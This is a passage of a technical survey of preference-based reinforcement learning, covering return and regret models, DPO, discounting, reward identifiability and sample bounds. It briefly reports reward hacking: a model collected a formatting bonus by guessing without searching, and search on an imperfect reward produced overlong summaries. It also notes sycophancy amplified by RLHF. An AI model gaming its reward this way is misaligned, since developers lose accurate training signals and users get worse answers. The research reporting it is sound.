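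Some larger systems no longer model comparisons by adding up rewards. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Its input is eight frames from each of two videos and a written instruction, and one output predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. A separate output estimates progress at each frame, from 0 to 1, and robots use this estimate as their reward. Training on comparisons affects the reward only because the two outputs share most of the network.

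The training procedure ranks these pairs without human judges, assuming that an expert's attempt is better than a failed one, a video of the requested task is better than a video of another task, and a video played forwards is better than one that is partly rewound. Adding such comparisons still improved the reward. On scenes absent from the training data, the rank correlation between the model's final progress estimates and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts rose from 0.31 to 0.54, and then to 0.64 when training included failed attempts. On a real robot arm, practice with this reward raised success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for a competing reward model. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

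Liang and colleagues also use the discount factor γ as a setting for the learning algorithm. When training from recorded data, they tried values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and their reward worked best at 0.9. They reason that frequent, accurate rewards let the agent look less far ahead, which makes its value estimates less noisy.

### One answer, one score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) established the usual training method for chat models. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y), which replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry model.

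For a language model, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends there. The return model then applies to a trajectory with a single step, so the discount has no effect. Researchers call this one-step problem a contextual bandit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts it with control tasks, where the learner can spread a trajectory's reward over its steps in whatever way best fits the data.

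Policy training changes what counts as a step. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training has to adjust the probability of each. In the standard arrangement, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, every token carries a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the last token also receives the whole score. Without a discount, the return of an answer is

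r(x, y) − β Σₜ log(π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ))

where aₜ is the token at position t, sₜ is the prompt plus all earlier tokens, π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used to keep the model close to its starting point. It discourages the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model by writing text unlike anything people compared.

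Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 and no discount. The γ in their objective, set to 27.8, is the weight on a term that keeps training the model on ordinary text, not a discount factor. Contractors preferred the largest resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

There is a good reason beyond convention to leave out the discount here. A discount would make the policy depend on an arbitrary constant, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the score scale. Suppose one answer has 300 tokens and a score of 2, and another has 1,000 tokens and a score of 3. With γ = 0.999, the discounted scores are 1.48 and 1.10, so the shorter answer wins. Subtracting 5 from both original scores changes no prediction about the comparison, but the discounted scores become −2.22 and −0.74, so the longer answer wins.

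A single score for a whole answer is a vague learning signal. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that it pushes all the tokens in much the same direction, whether or not each contributed to the score.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a technical report on an openly documented training recipe, shows that since 2022 training against learned preferences has become the last of several reinforcement learning stages. It now covers only open-ended answers. The developers put it last because models can exploit a learned reward, and a late, short stage gives them less time to do so. They took 75,815 prompts from a public dataset of human comparisons but ignored the human choices in it, and instead scored the model's new answers with an existing reward model.

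The recipe uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't affect the comparison. But the developers also penalised long answers only when their raw score was positive, so adding a constant can change which answers are penalised. The reward model gave people's preferred answers an average score of −4.2 on the dataset the developers used and 17.1 on another. This difference doesn't show which answers were better, but it affects how often the length penalty applies.

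This last stage raised the model's win rate against an older model from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, as judged by another language model.

### Direct Preference Optimization, token by token

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same method from a sum of token rewards:

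1. Each token has a hidden reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the person compares the plain sums of these rewards under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Let V(s) be the highest expected total of future rewards, minus drift penalties, that is available from state s. After the end of an answer, V is 0. The best policy is then π\*(aₜ|sₜ) = π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) exp((r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))/β).
3. Taking logarithms gives β log(π\*(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).
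4. Summed over an answer, each V cancels against the next except the one at the prompt, so Σₜ β log(π\*/π_ref) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀).
5. Two answers to the same prompt share V(s₀). The difference between their total rewards therefore equals the difference between their summed log-ratios, and P(y₁ ≻ y₂) is σ of that difference.

DPO replaces π\* with the model being trained and adjusts that model to make the person's choices more probable. For example, let β = 0.1, and suppose training has made one token of answer A four times as likely as before and another twice as likely. A's score is 0.1 × (log 4 + log 2), or about 0.21. If one token of answer B has become half as likely, B's score is about −0.07. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is σ(0.28), or 57%.

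The right-hand side in step 3 is the token's reward plus the change in V, a function of the state. Adding such a change is called potential shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. The log-ratio is therefore a valid reward for each token, but it may differ from the reward the derivation began with.

This reading requires both answers to start from the same prompt, since otherwise V(s₀) does not cancel. Both must also be complete, because an answer cut off at a length limit leaves a term for the value of what could have followed. The reading also assumes that the person does not discount. The same algebra works with γ below 1, but the log-ratio of token t is then weighted by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, the 500th token would count less than 1% as much as the first, which is implausible when someone is checking whether a long answer ends with the right result.

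The Markov assumption was a problem for the security robot, but it isn't one for language models, because the state contains all the text so far. A reward on the last token can therefore depend on the entire answer, so any way of scoring whole answers can be written as a sum of Markov token rewards. This also means that we can't tell from comparisons of whole answers which tokens earned the reward, since a reward of 2 on an early token gives the same total as a reward of 2 on the last one.

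Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless found signs that DPO locates mistakes. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries, then changed a correct summary of a post about a job offer to give the wrong salary and position level. The model's token scores were low on the wrong words and changed little elsewhere. This result is qualitative and comes from a few examples. As with clips, the ability must come from patterns across many comparisons.

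They also searched for whole answers with a high probability under the trained model, keeping five candidates at a time. This raised the win rate, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summary, by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, as often happens when a search exploits an imperfect reward.

Later work questions whether a language model's probabilities make good token rewards. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* argues that generating text conflicts with scoring it, so it trains a separate model for the scores. *TokenRatio* argues that splitting one comparison over many tokens doesn't directly require the best choice at each point in the text, so it applies a Bradley-Terry model to the choice of each next token.

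### Conversations and agent tasks

A conversation is a sequence of steps, but training often ignores this. One stage of *Rufus-Air* used 13,000 synthetic conversations with an average of 6.1 turns, and trained the model only on its reply to the last turn, with everything earlier as part of the prompt. Scores on a test of multi-turn instruction following rose from 31.1% to 55.8%, so treating a conversation as one step can work well when the earlier turns are given. But it can't teach a model to ask a question that will help three turns later.

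*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of DPO that compares two complete multi-turn attempts at the same query. Each attempt's score is the undiscounted sum of the log-ratios of all the model's actions. The paper criticizes this feedback as coarse, because when two attempts end in similar ways but differ in the quality of their intermediate steps, it is hard to tell which steps mattered.

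There is also a gap in the mathematics when DPO moves from single answers to agents. In step 2, the next state follows with certainty from the chosen token. A search engine or a user can respond in unpredictable ways, so the best policy depends on the average value of the possible next states. The values then no longer cancel completely, and the total becomes

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) = V(s₀) + Σₜ β log(π\*/π_ref) + Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)])

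The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each response from the outside world was than expected. A DPO loss on whole attempts leaves this sum out. If an agent wins a comparison because a vague search happened to return the right page, training makes vague searches more likely. Good and bad luck may partly even out over enough comparisons, but long attempts are expensive to collect.

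Many methods for agents give each attempt a single score instead of using preference comparisons. *PARL-MT* (2025), which trains models to call software functions during a conversation, compares each attempt's score with its batch average and applies the result equally to every token. The agent stages of *Rufus-Air* work similarly. For tool use and programming, an attempt receives 1 if it passes automatic tests at the end and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps. The tool-use stage raised success on simulated retail customer service from 74.0% to 83.8%. The programming stage gained only 2.2 points on a test of real software repairs, and that gain was gone in the finished model.

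The developers avoided learned preferences in these stages because their reward model could not reliably judge complex instructions or agent tasks. Hand-made rewards for steps also proved risky. In the web-search stage, the model learned to collect a small bonus for correctly formatted answers by guessing without searching, so the developers removed the bonus.

Multi-turn methods that discount use γ for different purposes. *DRIFT* (2026) uses it to favour solutions that take fewer turns. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), each turn receives its own reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns, so that early turns get some credit for what they made possible.

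Preferring fewer turns can be a mistake when the task needs persistence. During the *Rufus-Air* search training, which had no discount, the number of attempts with more than 45 tool calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of these that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%. A typical successful attempt took about 25 calls. A discount of 0.95 per call would have made a success after 45 calls worth 36% as much as one after 25. This would have discouraged long searches even as they succeeded more often.

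*TRACE* (2026), a method for making models resist attacks spread over several turns, uses a discounted sum of later rewards to decide how strongly to train each position in a reply. In a direct test, attacks on one model succeeded 40.3% of the time with a discount of 0.9 and 27.1% with 0.5. The paper points out that earlier positions have more rewards still to come. If all the rewards are equal, the first position can have almost ten times the weight of the last at 0.9, but less than twice the weight at 0.5.

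*ARF-RLHF* (2025) comes closest to the original return model. It scores each turn of a conversation by positive minus negative sentiment, adds up the scores with later turns discounted more, and compares the total with that of a reference conversation. With γ = 0.9, the tenth turn would count 39% as much as the first. If users judge a conversation mainly by whether it solved their problem in the end, this discount gives the most weight to the early turns, which matter least to them.

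## How much of the reward function can the comparisons reveal?

Even with unlimited answers, several reward functions may explain a person's comparisons equally well. This problem, called partial identifiability, is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour. If they don't, more data of the same kind cannot show what the agent should do.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions are consistent with each common kind of data. By the paper's test, a kind of data is good enough for finding the best policy if any change to the reward function that alters the best policy also alters the data.

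### Potential shaping

One change that can be hard to detect is potential shaping, which appeared earlier in the derivation of Direct Preference Optimization. With a discount, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ gives every state a number and gives 0 to states where the task ends. Over n steps, the return becomes

G′ = Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]
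= G + Σₜ [γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)]
= G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As in that derivation, the terms for the intermediate states cancel. In an endless trajectory, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀). The returns of two endless trajectories with the same start change by the same amount, so the comparison between them stays the same. A clip stops after n steps, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and it differs between clips that end in different states.

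For example, suppose a person doesn't care whether a robot is in the hall or the kitchen, so the true reward is 0 everywhere. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(kitchen) = 10 and Φ(hall) = 0. After shaping, entering the kitchen earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and each further step there earns 9 − 10 = −1. A robot that enters at once and stays forever has a return of 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0, the same as one that stays in the hall. But a clip of its first three steps has a return of 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 = 7.29. With the shaped reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people almost always choose this clip over three steps in the hall, while with the true reward it predicts an even split. So comparisons of clips can rule out the shaped reward even though comparisons of endless trajectories from the hall can't.

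### What unlimited answers determine

The table gives the results that Skalse and colleagues prove for returns and comparisons. "Whole trajectories" continue forever or until the task ends, and clips can have any length. The results assume that γ is known and that noisy answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level. If the noise level is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too.

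| Unlimited data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping by any Φ that is 0 at every start state |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping by any Φ with the same value at every start state |
| Perfect comparisons of clips | Always the scale; in some tasks, everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are 0 |
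| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale, and shaping by any Φ with the same value at every start state |
| Perfect comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly the scale, and shaping by any Φ with the same value at every start state |

In every row, the data also can't reveal rewards for steps that never occur in them. For clips, these are steps that the transition rule makes impossible. For whole trajectories, they also include steps that the agent can't reach from any start state.

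The second row can be proved by comparing a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose return is 0. The log-odds of choosing the one-step clip equal the step's reward, so if people choose it 73% of the time, the reward is about 1. Repeating this comparison for every possible step gives the whole reward function.

For whole trajectories, the log-odds give the difference between any two returns, and so determine all returns up to one shared constant. This leaves only shaping undetermined. Suppose the returns under r and r′ differ by the same constant on every whole trajectory. A given route to a state s contributes the same amount to each function's return whatever follows, so the return from s under r minus the return from s under r′ must be the same for every continuation. Let Φ(s) be this difference. The reward for a step from s to s′ is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′, so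 r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is a shaped version of r.

How much perfect comparisons of clips reveal about the reward function depends on the task. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is as good as taking the first twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. If the agent instead earns something on its first step and nothing afterwards, there is no such tie, and any positive reward for the first step would produce the same comparison results.

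### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy answers determine more of the reward function than perfect ones do. An example from Knox and colleagues shows what perfect answers leave out. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a gamble with an even chance of winning r_win or losing 10. Each outcome ends the task.

| | r_win = 9 | r_win = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of outcomes | win, safe, lose | win, safe, lose |
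| Expected reward of the gamble | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best action | safe | gamble |

As with the crash in the driving example, perfect rankings of the outcomes can't reveal the best action, but a choice between the safe outcome and the gamble itself would. Knox and colleagues also prove that if people judged by regret, their comparisons would reveal the best action.

With Bradley-Terry noise, error rates provide the missing information. Suppose a person chooses the better outcome with probability σ(gap/10). They choose the safe outcome over the loss 73.1% of the time, and the win over the safe outcome 75.0% of the time if r_win is 11 but only 71.1% if it is 9. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the person chooses the win over the safe outcome more often than the safe outcome over the loss.

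However, distinguishing 75.0% from 73.1% at two standard errors would take about 4,200 answers to each question. A more careful person would be even harder to learn from. If they instead chose the better option with probability σ(gap), they would wrongly reject a win of 11 about once in 60,000 answers and a win of 9 about once in 8,000. Raters usually see each pair only once, so an algorithm has to estimate these frequencies from similar pairs.

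Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy answers depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. For the even gamble, the method works with any noise that depends only on the size of the gap and falls as the gap grows. For other gambles, the assumed form of the noise can change what the agent should do. Suppose the chance of losing is 20%, so the gamble is worth taking if the loss is less than four times the win. Suppose also that people choose the win over the safe outcome 73% of the time, and the safe outcome over the loss 98.8% of the time. Under the logistic function, these answers imply that the loss is 4.4 times the win, so the agent should play safe. Under the probit model, the same answers imply that it is 3.7 times the win, so the agent should gamble.

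### Adding a constant to every reward

Many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal. Knox and colleagues consider a grid world in which every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If an algorithm instead learns a reward of +1 per step, the best policy is never to reach the goal, since each extra step adds reward.

Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish a reward function from the same function with a constant c added. The constant raises the partial return of every n-step clip by cn, or by c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) with discounting. Both clips gain the same amount, so the difference between their returns stays the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry probability.

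The constant is harmless if all trajectories have the same length. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* fixes the number of steps, so it can treat uniform shifts of all returns as irrelevant to the policy. The constant is also harmless in discounted tasks that never end, where it is a form of potential shaping. If Φ = k in every state, shaping adds γk − k = −(1 − γ)k to each step. In a task that can end, Φ must be 0 at the end, so the final step gets −k instead. This larger change exactly offsets the effect of stopping early. A plain constant lacks this correction, so it can change the best policy in these tasks.

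The problem also appears in practice. Knox and colleagues report that, with both simulated and human answers, the return model performed catastrophically in grid worlds where episodes could end, unless they added a workaround. They suggest this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length. Christiano and colleagues avoided it in Atari by hiding the ends of games from the agent.

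This is consistent with the result that noisy comparisons of clips determine every reward, because Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, whereas Knox and colleagues compare only clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues also treat γ as unknown. In the grid world, a person who prefers one step of walking to two shows that a step has a negative reward, which rules out +1.

Comparisons of fixed-length clips can fail to show which behaviour is better even when no gamble is involved. In another example, adapted from Knox and colleagues, a robot on a landing can drop to the floor below, with a reward of −10, or walk down two flights of stairs, with a reward of −4 each. Walking is better, at −8 in total. Perfect comparisons of single steps show only that a flight is better than a drop. That would still be true if each flight had a reward of −6, but dropping would then be better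 than walking. Noisy comparisons would also reveal that the gap between the two rewards is 6. But rewards of −7 for a flight and −13 for a drop have the same gap, and they make dropping better, at −13 against −14. Comparing one drop with two flights would show which is better.

People may not be able to compare clips of different lengths in the way the model assumes. Someone who sees a two-second clip next to a four-second one might judge how well the robot moves in each, without penalising the extra time. A more natural solution is to include clips in which the robot reaches the goal early, and to fix the reward after that at 0. If one robot arrives after two of four steps and another wanders for all four, their totals are −2 and −4 under the true reward, but 2 and 4 under the wrong one. A preference for the robot that arrives rules out the wrong reward.

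Rewards learned for language models have a similar unknown constant for each prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, for a fixed set of items, Bradley-Terry scores are unique up to one constant if the comparisons connect every item to every other through a chain of wins. No such chain connects answers to different prompts, so any link between their scores comes from how the reward network generalises. The unknown constants don't affect which answer to a prompt is best, but they matter if a developer uses one cut-off score for all prompts, for example to decide which answers to keep.

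### Using the reward in the same environment or a new one

Most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent uses the learned reward in the environment where the algorithm learned it. Shaping, positive scaling and changes to the rewards for unreachable steps all leave the set of best policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues find that either exact returns or noisy comparisons are enough to find a best policy, but that perfect comparisons are not always enough, as in the gamble.

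The scale does matter for methods that don't simply maximise reward. Some algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour, and chat-model training subtracts the drift penalty. Doubling every reward halves the relative weight of either term, so the resulting policy changes.

A new environment makes more of the ambiguity matter:

- **New steps become possible.** The old comparisons say nothing about their rewards, so the learned values depend entirely on how the network generalises.
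- **Outcomes become less certain.** If the floor was dry in training and is now slippery, the agent needs to know how much worse a fall is than a slow walk. Perfect rankings may not have revealed this.
- **The task can now end early.** A constant that was harmless in an endless task can then make the agent rush towards the end or avoid it.
- **The discount changes.** Shaping is safe only for the γ used to construct it. In the kitchen example, entering and staying has a return of 0 at γ = 0.9, but 9 − 1 = 8 at γ = 0.5 and 9 − 99 = −90 at γ = 0.99. The first agent is indifferent to the kitchen, the second seeks it out and the third avoids it.

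Changes in the transition rule alone are a bigger problem for rewards learned from demonstrations. Suppose an action leads to each of two states half the time. Rewards of 5 and −5 for those states have the same average as rewards of 0 and 0, so they lead to the same policy, and we can't tell them apart by watching an expert. If the action leads to the first state 90% of the time in a new environment, the first pair averages 4 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, demonstrations from the old environment are consistent with any average reward in the new one. Comparisons of clips avoid this problem because each clip shows which state came next. The problem also disappears if the reward is known to depend only on the state and action.

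These results classify ambiguity as harmless or harmful, but don't measure how harmful it is. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that most algorithms arbitrarily pick one of the reward functions that fit the data and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the policy that minimizes the worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit.

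In the gamble, suppose we know only that r_win is between 0 and 20. Compared with the better choice, always playing safe loses 5 on average if r_win is 20, and always gambling loses 5 if it is 0. Gambling half the time limits the average loss to 2.5 in either case. This loss also indicates how much we could gain by asking another question. But how often to gamble depends on the assumed limits. If r_win could be as high as 110, minimising the largest possible average loss would mean gambling 91% of the time, even though the person's comparisons would be the same.

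### How many answers it takes

With a finite number of answers, even the parts of the reward that are identifiable come with errors. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They fit the weights θ by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

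√( (1/n) Σᵢ [(θ̂ − θ)·xᵢ]² ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here θ̂ is the estimate, n is the number of answers and xᵢ is the difference between the features of the two items in pair i. For whole trajectories with a shared start state, xᵢ is the difference between their feature totals. The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted gap between two items that people compared. Halving the bound on this error takes about four times as many answers.

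The limit covers only the kinds of differences that appear in the data. Suppose raters compare A with B thousands of times but C with A only once, and C's true reward is 1 lower than A's. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest reward that the limits on the weights allow, and an agent that picks the highest fitted reward chooses C. More comparisons of A with B don't correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however large n is: in one task with four actions, picking the action with the highest fitted reward always has an expected loss of at least 0.1.

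Their remedy is a pessimistic algorithm. It keeps every set of weights close enough to the best fit, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, C could still be very bad, so the algorithm avoids it. The algorithm's loss in the four-action task shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues argue that the drift penalty in chat-model training has a similar effect.

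A pessimistic algorithm also has to deal with the unknown constant. Comparisons can't show how good a trajectory is on its own, so its lowest possible value could be almost anything. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues therefore score each policy by how much better it is than a reference set of trajectories, such as those in the data (*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Their method allows neural networks and rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, but they note that its planning step is computationally hard in general.

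In their guarantee, the number of answers needed for an error of ε grows as κ²/ε², where 1/κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns return gaps into choice probabilities. For the logistic function, κ is about 57 if gaps can be as large as 4, and about 22,000 if they can be as large as 10. The larger range multiplies the guaranteed number of answers by about 150,000. This is the finite-data version of the problem in the gamble, where the careful person's rare mistakes reveal little about the size of a large gap. The guarantee covers the worst case, so real tasks may need far fewer answers. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the same slope constant.

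Zhan and colleagues also prove that frequent good steps in the data are not enough if good trajectories are missing. Suppose a robot uses tool X or tool Y at each of two steps, each tool earns the same reward at either step, and there is no discount. If the data contain only the orders XY and YX, each tool appears in half of the first steps and half of the second. But XY and YX have the same total reward whichever tool is better, so no number of comparisons between them can show whether XX or YY is best. If an engineer recorded the reward of each step, a few trajectories would be enough to show this.

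Long tasks make this requirement harder to meet. If the policy that collected the data chooses correctly half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million is correct throughout. In the worst case, the number of answers needed grows by the same factor. Far fewer answers can be enough if the reward has a simple structure, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

An agent that collects its own data can avoid some of these problems by choosing which comparisons to request. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) select batches of trajectory pairs that should reveal the most about the reward. They prove limits on the agent's total loss during training and on the loss of its final policy. In their experiments, the method was competitive with learning from the true reward and needed few comparisons.

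The form of the questions matters too. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, still leads to the right weights if the model is correct, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives more precise estimates once there is enough data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the theory to tasks with several objectives and four possible answers to each comparison, and proves that the fitting problem is then no longer convex. An algorithm can therefore get stuck on a reward that fits better than similar ones but may not be the best overall.

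*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of the predicted comparison probabilities, which the answers to the comparisons determine, so it largely avoids the question of which reward is the true one. This is sensible if the goal is to behave in ways people prefer to a known reference policy, but less useful for someone who wants to reuse the reward in another environment.

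### When people don't answer as the model assumes

All these guarantees assume a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens to rewards learned from demonstrations when that assumption fails. They argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely correct, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the reward. They give exact conditions for the standard models of demonstrators, but these conditions don't automatically carry over to comparisons.

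*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test of whether any set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the comparisons. The log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Comparisons can fail this test even if nobody's preferences are cyclic, because people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The fitted scores may then reverse the ranking that people would give after careful thought.

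Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's strengths are hard to see in a short clip. People choose A over B 51% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce all three figures, because the 51% and the 95% together imply that people choose A over C about 95% of the time. If people see each pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the items by their average win rates, which are 53% for A, 72% for B and 25% for C. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that people choose it over A 64% of the time, although they actually do so 49% of the time. Collecting more answers in the same proportions reduces the statistical uncertainty in the fitted scores but doesn't correct the ranking.

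*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the ranking of groups of answers can be reversed in a similar way. In its example with four answers, the average log-odds favour one pair over the other, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the favoured pair a lower average reward.

The fitted score can also reflect how the dataset was assembled. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), if the chosen and rejected items are statistically independent given the prompt, an item's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen items to its frequency among rejected ones. An answer that makes up 30% of the chosen items and 10% of the rejected ones gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1.

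Passing the cycle test doesn't prove that the scores measure what people want. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that a systematic liking for familiar formats or concise answers can fit Bradley-Terry scores perfectly. If this habit adds 2 to the score of every short answer, a long answer that people would rate 1 higher than a short one on reflection still loses to it 73% of the time. The comparisons determine only the sum of quality and habit, so they can't show how much of it is habit.

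## Do people judge a clip by the reward inside it?

The return model scores a clip only by the rewards inside it, but people can also see where the clip starts and where it leaves the agent. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that solves the problem of different start states, and Christiano and colleagues left it to their instructions for raters.

Wirth and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with comparing single actions. An expert can judge an action by its immediate reward or by everything likely to follow from it. Judgements of immediate reward are hard to use because they don't show how to weigh a good step in one state against a good step in another. If the expert judges long-term results instead, the agent only has to take the preferred action in every state, but the expert must know how things are likely to turn out.

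Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. The first contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the return model predicts that people prefer the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

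### The regret of a clip

Their alternative is that people compare clips by regret, which appeared earlier in its discounted form. Without discounting or chance, the regret of an n-step clip is

V\*(s₀) − (Σₜ rₜ + V\*(sₙ))

The first term is the highest return available at the start of the clip. The bracketed term is the reward the agent earned during the clip plus the highest return still available at the end.

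Suppose a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape −5 and everything else 0. Suppose also that the first car can no longer avoid the wall when its clip ends, and the second car could not have done better than a scrape.

| Clip | V\* at the start | Reward in the clip | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

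The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry form. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is the logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's regret. In a task where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, a clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the return model predicts an even split. The clip towards the goal has a regret of 0 and the clip away from it has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the clip towards the goal.

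Subtracting V\*(s₀) also corrects for differences in start state. For example, a chess player who begins a queen ahead gets credit only for how well they play from that position.

When chance plays a part, the formula above mixes good decisions with good luck. In the earlier even gamble between winning 9 and losing 10, playing safe for 0 is best, so V\* at the start is 0, and a clip in which the gamble wins has a regret of 0 − 9 = −9. That makes it better than a clip of the best action. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues add a correction for luck to each step. If Q\*(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the regret of a step becomes

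V\*(s) − [r + V\*(s′)] + [r + V\*(s′) − Q\*(s, a)] = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) = −A\*(s, a)

The action's outcome cancels out, leaving the negated optimal advantage. The gamble now has a regret of 0.5 whether it wins or loses.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the version without the correction as a separate model called change in expected return. It is the negative of the first formula, so a higher value is better.

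| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Negated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 9 | 9 | −0.5 |
| Play safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | −10 | −0.5 |

According to the regret model, people tend to prefer a clip of someone playing safe to one of someone winning. This is plausible if they judge the decisions, but less so if they judge the results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do.

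The regret and return models agree in the special case where chance plays no part and both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends. V\*(s₀) is then the same for both clips and V\*(sₙ) is 0, so their regrets differ only by the difference in their partial returns. Comparisons of these whole trajectories therefore can't show which model is right.

### Why regret reveals the best actions

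Knox and colleagues' proof that comparisons by regret reveal the best policy assumes unlimited answers about every pair of clips of some fixed length. Beyond that, it needs only that people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal:

1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.
2. The clips that win or tie all their comparisons are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions.
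3. An action is optimal in a state if and only if it appears there in one of these top-ranked clips. The top-ranked clips therefore determine all the optimal policies.
4. Suppose a learner finds another reward function and discount factor that predict the same answers. They produce the same top-ranked clips, and so the same optimal policies.

The proof doesn't depend on how often people make mistakes, so it covers people who never make any. It also explains why adding a constant to every reward is less of a problem here. If the constant changes which actions are best, it also changes how the clips rank by regret, so people's answers rule out the changed rewards.

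But the result that the learner recovers the best policy assumes that raters already know which actions are optimal, at least well enough to favour them.

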